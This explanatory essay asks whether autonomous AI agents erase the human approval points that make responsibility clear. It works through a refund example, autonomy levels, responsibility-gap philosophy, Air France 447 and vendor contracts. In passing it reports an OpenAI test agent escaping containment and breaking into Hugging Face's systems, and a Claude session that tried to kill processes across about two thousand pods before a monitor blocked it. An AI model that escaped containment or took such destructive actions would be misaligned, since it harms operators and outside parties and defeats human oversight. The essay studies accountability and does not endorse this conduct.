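# Whether autonomy in AI agents removes the human checkpoints that make responsibility clear

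## What AI agents, checkpoints and clear responsibility are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools to do things such as run code, send messages or make payments. Supervision ranges from a person accepting or refusing every action before it happens to the agent finishing the whole job before anyone reads about it, if anyone ever does. A checkpoint is any point at which a person can see what the agent is doing or about to do, and can stop or change it. Checkpoints take time, and much of an agent's value comes from working without them. But a checkpoint can also leave a record of who made a decision, and people disagree about what happens to responsibility when there is no such record.

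### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop in which they work. The model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome, and repeats. The report does not count a system without that loop as an agent. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, turns that text into actions, such as tool calls, and feeds the results back to the model. The harness can also hold a tool call until a person approves it.

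*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, describes a typical run. A user tells the agent to fix some failing tests but doesn't specify the steps. The agent might then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

A chatbot given the same request would suggest a fix, and somebody would have to copy it into the program. That person serves as a checkpoint, even though nobody designed one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, similarly notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. The legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an AI that only analyses and presents information leaves regulatory responsibility where it was,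 because a human makes the final decision. They add "in theory at least", since people may come to rubber-stamp whatever the system suggests.

### One refund, with and without approval

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and sets what it may do. The shop bought the agent from a vendor, which built it on another company's model.

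A customer asks for £180 back on a coat. The shop refunds unwanted goods up to 30 days after delivery. The coat arrived 41 days ago, but its belt was missing and the shop sent one on later, so the order record holds two delivery dates, the second only 12 days old. The run goes like this:

1. The shop's standing instruction supplies the goal: settle refund requests under the returns policy.
2. The model writes a plan: look up the order, compare the delivery date with the policy, pay or refuse, tell the customer.
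3. A tool call goes to the order database.
4. The result comes back with both dates. The model takes the later one and concludes that the request is in time.
5. The next step is another tool call, which asks the payment system to send £180.

In the first version, the harness pauses here and shows an approval prompt to a clerk, Joan Pike. The prompt gives the amount, the customer's name and a short explanation that the order was delivered 12 days ago, inside the 30-day window. Pike clicks "approve", the money goes out, and the agent writes to the customer and closes the case. In the second version, the shop has switched the prompt off, and the payment goes through without anyone checking it.

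A month later, the finance department notices that the shop paid too late, and for a coat it never got back, and an investigator opens the records.

With the approval step in place, the log shows the agent's request, Pike's click, the time of each and, if the shop kept it, what the prompt displayed. The investigator can ask Pike why she said yes. She may have made an exception for a good customer or trusted the summary. The log doesn't show whether she thought about the request, though a click two seconds after the prompt appeared would strongly suggest that she didn't. Because the prompt left out the older date, she had little chance of catching the mistake.

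Without the approval, the log still shows the wrong date entering at the same step, so the investigator can explain how the error happened just as well. But nobody considered this particular payment. The other people involved made only general decisions, some of them months earlier. The South African technology news site ITWeb describes a very similar refund and asks which of them is responsible: whoever set up the agent, the engineers who gave it access to payments, or the manager who agreed to its use. Questioning the agent is a poor substitute for questioning Pike because, as Reed and colleagues point out, the plausible account a language model gives of its reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth.

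All of this depends on an adequate log. Products vary a good deal in traceability, the ability to establish afterwards what an agent did, on whose instruction and with whose permission. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's computer. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in only 10 of the 30 products they examined, and for many of the business products they could not tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

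The shop lost £180 both times. Pike's approval didn't prevent the loss, but it showed who made the decision. A checkpoint can do one of these things without the other, and neither determines who is accountable for the loss.

### Kinds of checkpoint

Approval of a single payment is only one way to put a person into an agent's run.

- Approval of an action holds up one tool call until a person accepts it. Claude Code's Manual setting does this for file edits and commands. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, reserves explicit confirmation for risky or irreversible steps such as fund transfers, so that each has a "responsibility anchor".
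- Approval of a plan comes before the agent changes anything. It suits work whose direction matters more than its details. It would not have saved the £180, because the plan was sound and the wrong date turned up only once the agent had read the order.
- Sign-off by a second person brings in somebody other than the one who asked for the work. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos handles its internal IT requests. For about 30% of tickets, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, and a qualified engineer must sign it off.
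- Interruption lets a person stop or redirect the agent partway. In Claude Code the Escape key cancels the running tool call. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, and none for four that run autonomously.
- Review afterwards comes too late for the action under review, but it can change how the agent handles the next one. At Dayos the agent closes about 60% of tickets, mostly password resets and the like, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The company allows this because it can reverse every action in that group.

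When a reviewer is distracted, an agent that needs approval waits for a response, while an agent that only allows interruption keeps working. Being able to interrupt is of very little use for a refund that takes seconds.

"Checkpoint" can also mean a saved copy of files that lets a user undo an agent's edits, which is how Anthropic uses the word. These copies do not require anyone to review anything, and they cannot reverse a payment.

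### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists other scales that grade an agent by its task performance or its own role. Grading by the user's role has the advantage of showing which checkpoints remain.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Checkpoints that survive |
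|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it | The user invokes or approves every action; the plan is the user's own |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent | Editing the plan, watching progress, taking over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work | Reviewing the plan, pausing the run, asking for changes; often no direct takeover |
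| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approving those actions; the agent displays its plan for information only |
| 5 | Observer | Watches | Activity logs and an emergency off switch |

The coat refund is at level 4 when Pike approves the payment and at level 5 when the shop turns off the approval prompt, which removes the last point at which the agent must wait for someone. The scale has no separate level for a second person's sign-off because it describes an agent and its user. A company has to add that rule itself. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so a product can operate at level 4 and have every consequential action approved without any person being involved in the approvals.

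"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" mainly argues that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can check with its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. The paper illustrates this with an example that keeps the model, tools, computer and request the same while autonomy varies. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user runs the searches and the agent offers summaries along the way. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts.

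This matters for responsibility because, on Feng's account, somebody at the vendor or the shop in the refund case decided to let payments go through without anyone approving them. If autonomy simply came with better models, nobody would have made that decision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds on this idea with its own five-level scale, which ties the autonomy an organisation allows to the accountability it is willing to assume.

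The choice of autonomy level is constrained, however. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long, complex sequences, and recommends reserving human decisions for defined points based on risk and reversibility. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that a user's involvement may worsen the result on very complex material. As agents improve, each approval therefore becomes more burdensome relative to what it adds, which encourages higher levels of autonomy.

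Staufer and colleagues, including Feng, applied the scale to the agents available at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents, which click through websites for their users, reached levels 4 and 5, and two of the five browser agents gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. People closely configure agents on business platforms while building them, but these agents then often run at levels 3 to 5, starting by themselves when an email arrives or a database changes. The marketing-software company HubSpot requires approval of actions by default when a customer sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

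### What "responsible" can mean

Asking who is responsible for the £180 can mean asking what caused the loss. A loss can have many causes, and a machine can be one of them. Here the causes included the agent's tool call, an order record that mixed up coats and belts and, in the first version, Pike's click.

Responsibility can also mean answerability, the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an outcome and accept its consequences. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) treats someone as answerable when people with the standing to demand reasons can demand them from that person. In its example, a research leader's email agent keeps declining meetings until a student has lost all supervision. The student may demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined.

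Someone who is answerable for an outcome may still not deserve blame. Baum and colleagues distinguish two replies that can clear that person of blame. A justification denies that anything was wrong. The shop's manager might show, for example, that a few mistaken refunds cost less than paying clerks to check them all. An excuse admits the fault but denies that blame would be fair, perhaps because the warehouse had begun to log spare parts as deliveries without telling anyone. If the manager can offer neither, blame may be fair.

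Liability is the legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can fall on a business whose staff did nothing blameworthy. Suppose the agent had made the opposite mistake and refused money the customer was legally owed. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's conduct as they are for an employee's, even when another company designed or supplied the agent.

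There are three answers to whether removing approvals also removes clear responsibility. The first is that autonomy removes responsibility, because an AI that makes and carries out its own decisions can "break the link between control and responsibility", as Reed and colleagues put it, and so create what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Reed and colleagues still think regulators can hold firms to account. The second is that responsibility stays with whoever delegates. Baum and colleagues hold that person answerable even for a harm nobody could foresee, if their role obliged them to guard against that kind of harm, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. The third is that approvals were seldom real supervision, and often did what *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against, which is to place responsibility on whoever was closest to the action without the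 authority, information, tools or time to stop it. More than one of these answers can be true, since a shop could be unable to tell who decided on a payment and still have to account for it.

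## How an approval ties an action to a person

When Joan Pike clicks "approve" on the £180 refund, her name goes into the log. Whether she is answerable for the payment depends on what she could see and do at that moment. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that oversight is meaningful only when the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. Reed and colleagues add expertise, since a reviewer may not understand what is on the screen. Someone also has to keep a record so that it is possible to establish later who decided.

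### What an approval has to contain

The reviewer must know what the agent is about to do and the relevant facts. The prompt Pike saw left out the older delivery date, so her click doesn't show that she chose to make a late refund. She agreed only to what the prompt described, and whoever designed it had a large share in the decision.

Authority means being allowed to refuse as well as to approve. Suppose the shop lets clerks authorise refunds only up to £100, but the prompt lets Pike approve a larger one. The investigator then has to ask who gave her that ability. Or suppose she may refuse, but a manager reverses every refusal. Her approvals then show only that she went along with the manager's decision.

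She also needs the time and the practical power to stop the payment. If the prompt releases the money after ten seconds without an answer, or if her "stop" button works only after the bank has paid, she can do little more than watch the payment go through.

A missing record, by contrast, affects only whether responsibility can be proved. If Pike saw both dates, was free to refuse and took five minutes over it, she made the decision and is answerable for it, even if the shop kept no log and can't prove it. Without a log, Pike also couldn't prove that the prompt in the original case had left out a date, so a record of what the reviewer saw protects the reviewer too. If a company logs every click but gives its reviewers poor information, it can easily identify who approved an action but will struggle to justify holding that person responsible.

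### The responsibility gap

These conditions are close to the ones that philosophers set for responsibility in general. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would increasingly leave nobody who met them. The argument runs as follows:

1. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts, being free to decide, and having real alternatives.
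2. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual, written or understood, that lays down how it will behave. While it behaves that way, the operator is in control and takes responsibility. Otherwise responsibility returns to the manufacturer. If you burn your house down with a candle, that is your doing, but if the candle explodes, the maker has to answer.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works. Its maker can't predict what it will do in a particular situation, so no manual can tell the operator. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.
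4. People often can't supervise it either. The machine may have information that they lack or act too fast for them, or supervision may cost too much.
5. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work.
6. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and blaming somebody anyway would be unjust.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the best average waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

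Step 4 bears directly on approvals. Matthias considers having an expert confirm every result from a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, and calls this obviously impossible, because the machine is meant for places with no expert and nobody would need it if an expert were always available. This argument does not hold in general, because checking a piece of work can take far less effort than doing it. That is why a shop might want both an agent and Pike. But the less effort she spends on each refund, the less she is likely to know about it.

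Step 3 fits the refund agent badly, because that agent did not learn while in use. Reed and colleagues raise a similar worry for a different reason. They distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. The shop set the goal of settling refund requests under its policy, and the agent decided how to interpret two delivery dates. An agent with that freedom can act in ways its user neither expected nor wanted, even if its model never changes.

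They point out that regulation assumes the people in charge can both foresee and control risks, and that solution autonomy weakens both abilities. They also doubt that managing an agent is like managing staff, partly because an agent may confuse correlation with causation or tolerate risks that its user would not. They conclude, more modestly than Matthias, that regulation that relies on human foresight and control may become increasingly unworkable.

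### Control at the moment of deployment

The strongest reply is that nobody needs to control each action, because somebody decided to deploy the agent, chose its tools and set its limits. Matthias comes close to this in a footnote, granting that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but setting that aside as "a different point". Artzt and deVadoss treat it as the main point, arguing that legal duties should follow from an organisation's choice to let an agent act without prior human review. On this view, the manager who switched off Pike's prompt approved all the later refunds by doing so.

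*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) applies the same analysis to a much larger case. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no human had directed each one. But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. OpenAI therefore set the terms under which the agent acted, even though no one can be identified as having approved any single action.

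At least one regulator has rejected the defence that no human made the decision. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. When the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, the Dutch data protection regulator replied that deploying such a system and using its output carries responsibility.

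A deployment decision is also a kind of approval and needs the same things. The manager must have authority to limit the agent, time to consider the limits and a record of what was decided. The manager also needs to know the agent's weaknesses, which is the hardest requirement to meet because the developer may know of some that the shop has never heard of. Reed and colleagues note that the law holds people who choose a machine responsible only for failures they could foresee and should have guarded against.

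DeBardeleben also argues that a person who approves a payment knows, before clicking, that a bad decision could damage their career, whereas an agent has no career to damage. The law can penalise the shop afterwards, which gives the shop a reason to take care, but unless the shop builds that care into its controls, liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". So somebody may still be answerable once the approval prompt is gone, but the only person with a reason to hesitate over that particular payment is no longer involved.

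The reply fails altogether if there is no deployer left. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and does harm years after its owner has died. They suggest courts could act against the agent itself, much as maritime law lets them seize a ship whose owner is out of reach. The agents that companies buy today are far from this, since each has a customer who pays for it and can turn it off.

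### Philosophers who deny the gap

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the problem as Matthias framed it. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm back to humans, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then nobody is a proper target and the demand for one is a mistake. (Danaher's own view is that gaps exist and that some of them are welcome.)

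The second half of the dilemma succeeds partly by definition. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter that also denies that AI must create a gap, describes the alleged gap as an urge to punish when there is no suitable candidate. Tigard calls that urge unfounded but does not remove it, which is unlikely to satisfy anyone whom an agent has harmed.

Tigard's later paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, is more useful to that person because it treats demanding answers as one way people locate responsibility in the first place. Vallor and Vierkant are sympathetic to this view in *Find the Gap* (2024). They argue that the machine can't appreciate moral reasons but the humans who design and operate it can, and that the purpose of addressing those humans is to get better conduct in future. The investigator at the shop can therefore question the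 manager before knowing whether the manager did anything wrong.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also distinguishes cases where nobody is responsible from cases where somebody is but we can't tell who, or how much. Its example of the second kind is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out each one's share.

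Removing an approval prompt mostly leaves people not knowing who made a decision, even though someone did. Someone at the shop turned off Pike's prompt, but if the shop has no record of who changed the setting, it doesn't know whom to ask.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm but not the act

If the manager knew that the agent would sometimes pay refunds it shouldn't, but not that it would mistake a belt for a coat, Matthias would regard that as too little knowledge. In another footnote, Matthias considers a manufacturer who knows that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and rejects that knowledge as an answer because it doesn't guarantee against errors.

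Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person can be answerable with even less foresight than the manager had. The argument starts from a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck, without any negligence. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but he would disrespect the parents if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. They are entitled to ask what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

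Kiener concludes from this case that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply a similar test to delegation.

With AI, many people can pass this test. In one of Kiener's cases, a self-driving car skids and crashes in fog. Carol had designed the software to speed up on clear roads, and it mistook a brief gap in the fog for one. Dan, the owner, had fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash. Both must answer for it, as must any testers, interface designers and regulators who contributed, and adding more people doesn't excuse anyone. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility and thinks the real challenge is dealing with it in practice.

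Matthias and Kiener can both be largely right. Matthias mainly feared that people would be condemned for what they could not control, and on Kiener's account, Carol and Dan can escape blame by showing that they took due care. A group of people may all owe an explanation for a harm even if nobody deserves to be condemned for it.

Whether the manager is answerable depends partly on how broadly the "type" of harm is defined. If it is "the agent does something wrong", every deployer had a duty to guard against everything, whereas nobody had a duty to guard against something as specific as "the agent confuses the delivery dates of a coat and its belt". Wrongful payment seems the right level for a refund agent, because preventing it is a large part of any refund process's purpose. Under that definition, the manager is answerable for the £180, and whether the manager is also to blame depends on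 the precautions, such as a limit on each payment or a regular check of a sample.

The risks a business can be expected to foresee also change with experience. Few businesses would once have thought to guard against an agent breaking into another company's computers. After the Hugging Face incident, a business that gives an agent wide access will find it harder to say it never thought of this.

### The moral crumple zone

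Keeping a person in the process can make responsibility less clear. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent, while the technology's reputation is protected. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though a car's crumple zone protects the driver. The paper is mainly about blame in the press and public opinion and does not cover legal liability.

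One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without that measurement, so the pilots had to take over, without the software that normally prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down.

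The cockpit made the stall hard to recognize. The angle of attack should have been about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at 10. By the time it reached 41, the computer was treating the reading as invalid and the stall warning had stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through his own control stick, and at one point one was pushing while the other pulled. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the pitot tubes froze.

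Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The official French report listed training, feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots. Elish connects this to how aviation divides up the work. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, while an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, only the pilot can be counted as having failed when a handover goes wrong.

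Flight 447 had much of what an approval is supposed to contain. The pilots had full authority on paper, and the flight recorders preserved what they did. Elish thinks they had enough time and information, in principle, to recover. But they could not make sense of the information, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying by hand. The record and the formal authority made the crew appear responsible, although other people had caused their confusion.

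The French courts took 17 years to reach that view. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, finding some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and Air France for inadequate training. The presiding judge said that nothing could be held against the pilots. RTTNews' *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

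Operators don't always take the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen indicated that no dose had been delivered when one had. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, inquiries had found the software error, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones to form when an accident makes the news at once, the operator could see that something was wrong, and the system did what its designers intended.

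Pike approved the refund, but the prompt left out the older date, so her click mainly attached her name to the payment. An investigator should ask who chose what the prompt displays. Anyone who reads the log quickly will blame Pike, because it shows that the prompt appeared, she clicked and the system paid, all as designed. Blaming her would be a reasonable place to start if the prompt had shown both dates and she had been free to refuse, with a few minutes to look into it, because she would then have made a decision about this payment. The same problem arises when a manager sends a clerk more prompts than anyone could read. The clerk's approvals still look complete in the log, but the manager has taken away the time needed to read the prompts.

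### Whether managers need new methods

There is a similar dispute in management. In 2025, for *Agentic AI at Scale*, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether holding agentic AI accountable "requires new management approaches". Of the panel, 69% agreed and 25% disagreed.

Those who agreed pointed to autonomy, opacity and speed. Jai Ganesh of the technology company Harman argued that traditional management suits predictable systems, and that agents need clear definitions of their roles, the decisions they may make and when they must refer a case to a human. Much of this can go unstated with employees because both they and their managers use judgement. Shelley McKinley of the software platform GitHub said that companies would have to redesign their processes so that people can trace, audit and interrupt an agent's decisions.

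Ben Dias of the airline group IAG disagreed. He said managers already delegate to people whose thinking they can't fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Amit Shah of the AI company Instalily went further, saying that people often demand new oversight models to avoid naming one accountable human.

The panellists were less divided than they appear from the vote. Some objected to the idea that software could be accountable at all, and many on both sides wanted people to remain accountable. The two sides differed over whether the usual ways of supervising staff are enough for AI agents. Dias's comparison is a good argument for boundaries and monitoring, but it leaves out DeBardeleben's point that an employee has something to lose.

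Shah's demand for a name is sound if the company names the right person. He lists aviation among the fast and opaque systems that people already know how to govern, and for Flight 447 the named person was the pilot in command. A shop could meet the same demand by naming Pike, but it would do better to name the manager who decides which refunds she sees, what information appears in the prompt and when the agent can pay without her approval.

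## How vendors advertise autonomy and assign supervision to customers

The manager who switched off Pike's prompt chose among options that a vendor had designed and advertised, under a contract the vendor had written. Vendors sell agents partly on how long they can work unsupervised, but their documentation and contracts tend to assign supervision to the customer.

### Four products and their terms

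In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic introduced a setting in which a model, instead of a person, reviews each tool call and allows or blocks it. Until then, Claude Code's default had asked for approval so often that developers couldn't start a large task and walk away. With *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic made the setting standard for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and promoted models that customers could leave running for hours.

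OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, run continuously in the background instead of waiting for someone to open a chat. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that each has its own cloud computer and can connect to over 4,000 apps. For example, a dot might find an unsent invoice and prepare it for approval. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) offered developers infrastructure to keep their own agents running for days.

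Replit sells an agent that writes software for people who describe what they want. In November 2026 it launched Missions, in which the customer sets a goal, a budget and some boundaries, and a group of agents works out the rest (Replit, 2026). Replit says its own agents built DataCat, a tool for monitoring the company's software, in two days on a budget of $3,000. Another goal it suggests is winning a company's first ten paying enterprise customers, with the agents working out which industries and buyers to pursue. *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (Masad, 2026) presents this as the future of companies in general, with people setting the direction and agents doing the work.

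The fourth product, HubSpot's Breeze, lets a business set up agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues say these agents work mostly inside the company's own databases and tools.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and separate commercial terms apply to Team and Enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a section on dots. *AI Output Disclaimer and User Responsibility*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, summarises Replit's contract as it stood before a revision in August 2026. The HubSpot entries below are based on Staufer and colleagues' account of the product, not on its contract.

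| Product | Autonomy on offer | Supervision expected of the customer | What falls to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Works "for hours on large tasks" | Personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems | Responsibility for "all Actions" |
| OpenAI dots | Run continuously in the background | Oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences" | Responsibility for what dots do, share and buy on the user's behalf |
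| Replit Agent and Missions | Plan, build and test towards a goal, for days if necessary | Approving sensitive actions with "a real review, not a click-through" | Checking the output before using it; Replit accepts no liability for problems it causes |
| HubSpot Breeze | Starts by itself when an event or a change in the data triggers it | Deciding during set-up which actions need approval (by default, they do) | Setting up guardrails for the particular agent |

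OpenAI was quick to write dots into its contract. ConductAtlas dates the new clause to 30 September, a day after the launch.

Anthropic's consumer terms also limit what the company could owe a user whose agent did serious damage. As far as the law allows, the most it would pay is $100 or the user's fees for the previous six months, whichever is greater. Users also promise to cover Anthropic's losses from claims over what the agent does for them. (Whether such terms affect an injured outsider, who never agreed to them, is a separate legal question.)

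Terms like these are common. ConductAtlas found clauses similar to Replit's at 287 of 352 platforms. Loyal Agents, a project that wants agent providers to accept duties such as loyalty and care, compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four left the risk with the user, and paying for a better plan made no material difference. Vercel, a platform for building and running websites, has changed its terms to cover actions that AI takes on a customer's account, including actions by other companies' AI tools.

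Vendors can accept more of the risk. OpenAI promises to protect its API and business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer ignored or turned off the relevant safety features. OpenAI's section on dots contains no such promise. A vendor could similarly promise to cover an agent's wrongful payment as long as the customer had kept the recommended approvals switched on.

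### When the sales pitch and the safety advice conflict

In its August announcement, Anthropic mostly argues that people should approve fewer actions by hand, but it ends by recommending that they still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. Users can follow both pieces of advice if they know in advance which jobs are risky. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, does this by switching out of auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure and checking each tool call himself (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

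Supervising an agent is much harder when the risk appears partway through a job. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran, which Anthropic reasonably counts as a success. But a user who is asleep while a job like this runs can't review the dangerous step, and may have had no reason to expect one.

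The consumer terms assign users still more supervision. Users should not rely on any action "without independently confirming" its accuracy. Read literally, this means checking everything an agent did in a seven-hour run. Such a check is more useful for a research summary than for a deleted database, because confirming the deletion doesn't restore the data.

OpenAI's standard is easier to meet because it varies with the stakes, and a dot's owner can set rules that block some actions and require approval for others. But for purchases, the terms rely heavily on the owner to monitor the account and report errors promptly, by which time the money has been spent.

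Replit markets Missions for complex work that a team has had no time or capacity to do, and such a team may well have no capacity to review the work either. Yet in its documentation, Replit takes responsibility only for generating the code and leaves the customer to verify that it is correct, secure and properly licensed. Replit also tells customers that they are responsible for the human step when the agent proposes to publish an app or change a secret, such as a password one program uses to access another.

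### What vendors disclose

Customers can supervise an agent better if they know how it tends to fail. The latest AI Agent Index suggests that vendors seldom tell them. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could act with little oversight, handle a range of tasks and run without software engineering expertise. Each also had to have a large public following or a prominent or highly valued developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, using public information available on 31 December 2025. They did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on four of the 30 products.

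The largest gaps were in safety. Of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (the developer's account of tests and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model, even though an agent's tools, memory and planning affect what it does. By contrast, nine agents had published scores on capability tests.

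Vendors did not reliably disclose more about more autonomous agents. The AI Agent Index (2025) website lists 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, and only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out a request without further approval, was among the most autonomous products in the sample, yet the index lists no safety evaluation specific to it and no outside testing. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

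Information about oversight was also patchy. Nine products had no documented guardrails, and seven of the 13 business platforms had documented guardrails that customers could set up but no documented way to contain the agent. Twelve products either gave users no way to monitor usage or only told them when they had reached a limit.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* calls basic safety disclosure "dangerously lagging". The Index leaves out agents built for a single field, and dots and Missions came too late to be included. It is also stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of danger, because a company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing. But customers can't base their supervision on test results they can't see, however good the tests are.

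### The vendors' case

Vendors can fairly say that customers asked for fewer interruptions. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building his own automatic approver before Anthropic released one. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," he told Vorwerck. One night he left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it produced three pull requests (proposed code changes). If the agent had needed approval at every step, Zhou would have had to stay up or it would have spent most of the night waiting for him.

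Unattended work of this kind is much of what customers pay for. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. It's unclear how much of that difference auto mode caused, since keen users may already have been more productive. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work. Anthropic also argues that people approve prompts out of habit, and that in its own tests its automated reviewer stopped more dangerous commands than people did. If that is right, showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make agents less safe.

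The vendor also knows less than the customer about what is at stake. The same command might delete a student's practice files or a hospital's records. Evan Magnussen, who manages engineering systems at the healthcare company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he didn't want Claude speaking for him. Zhou lets Claude write code but checks its reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. A vendor couldn't easily have guessed these preferences, so it makes sense to offer settings, explain the risks and let customers choose. Kunsman accepts that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

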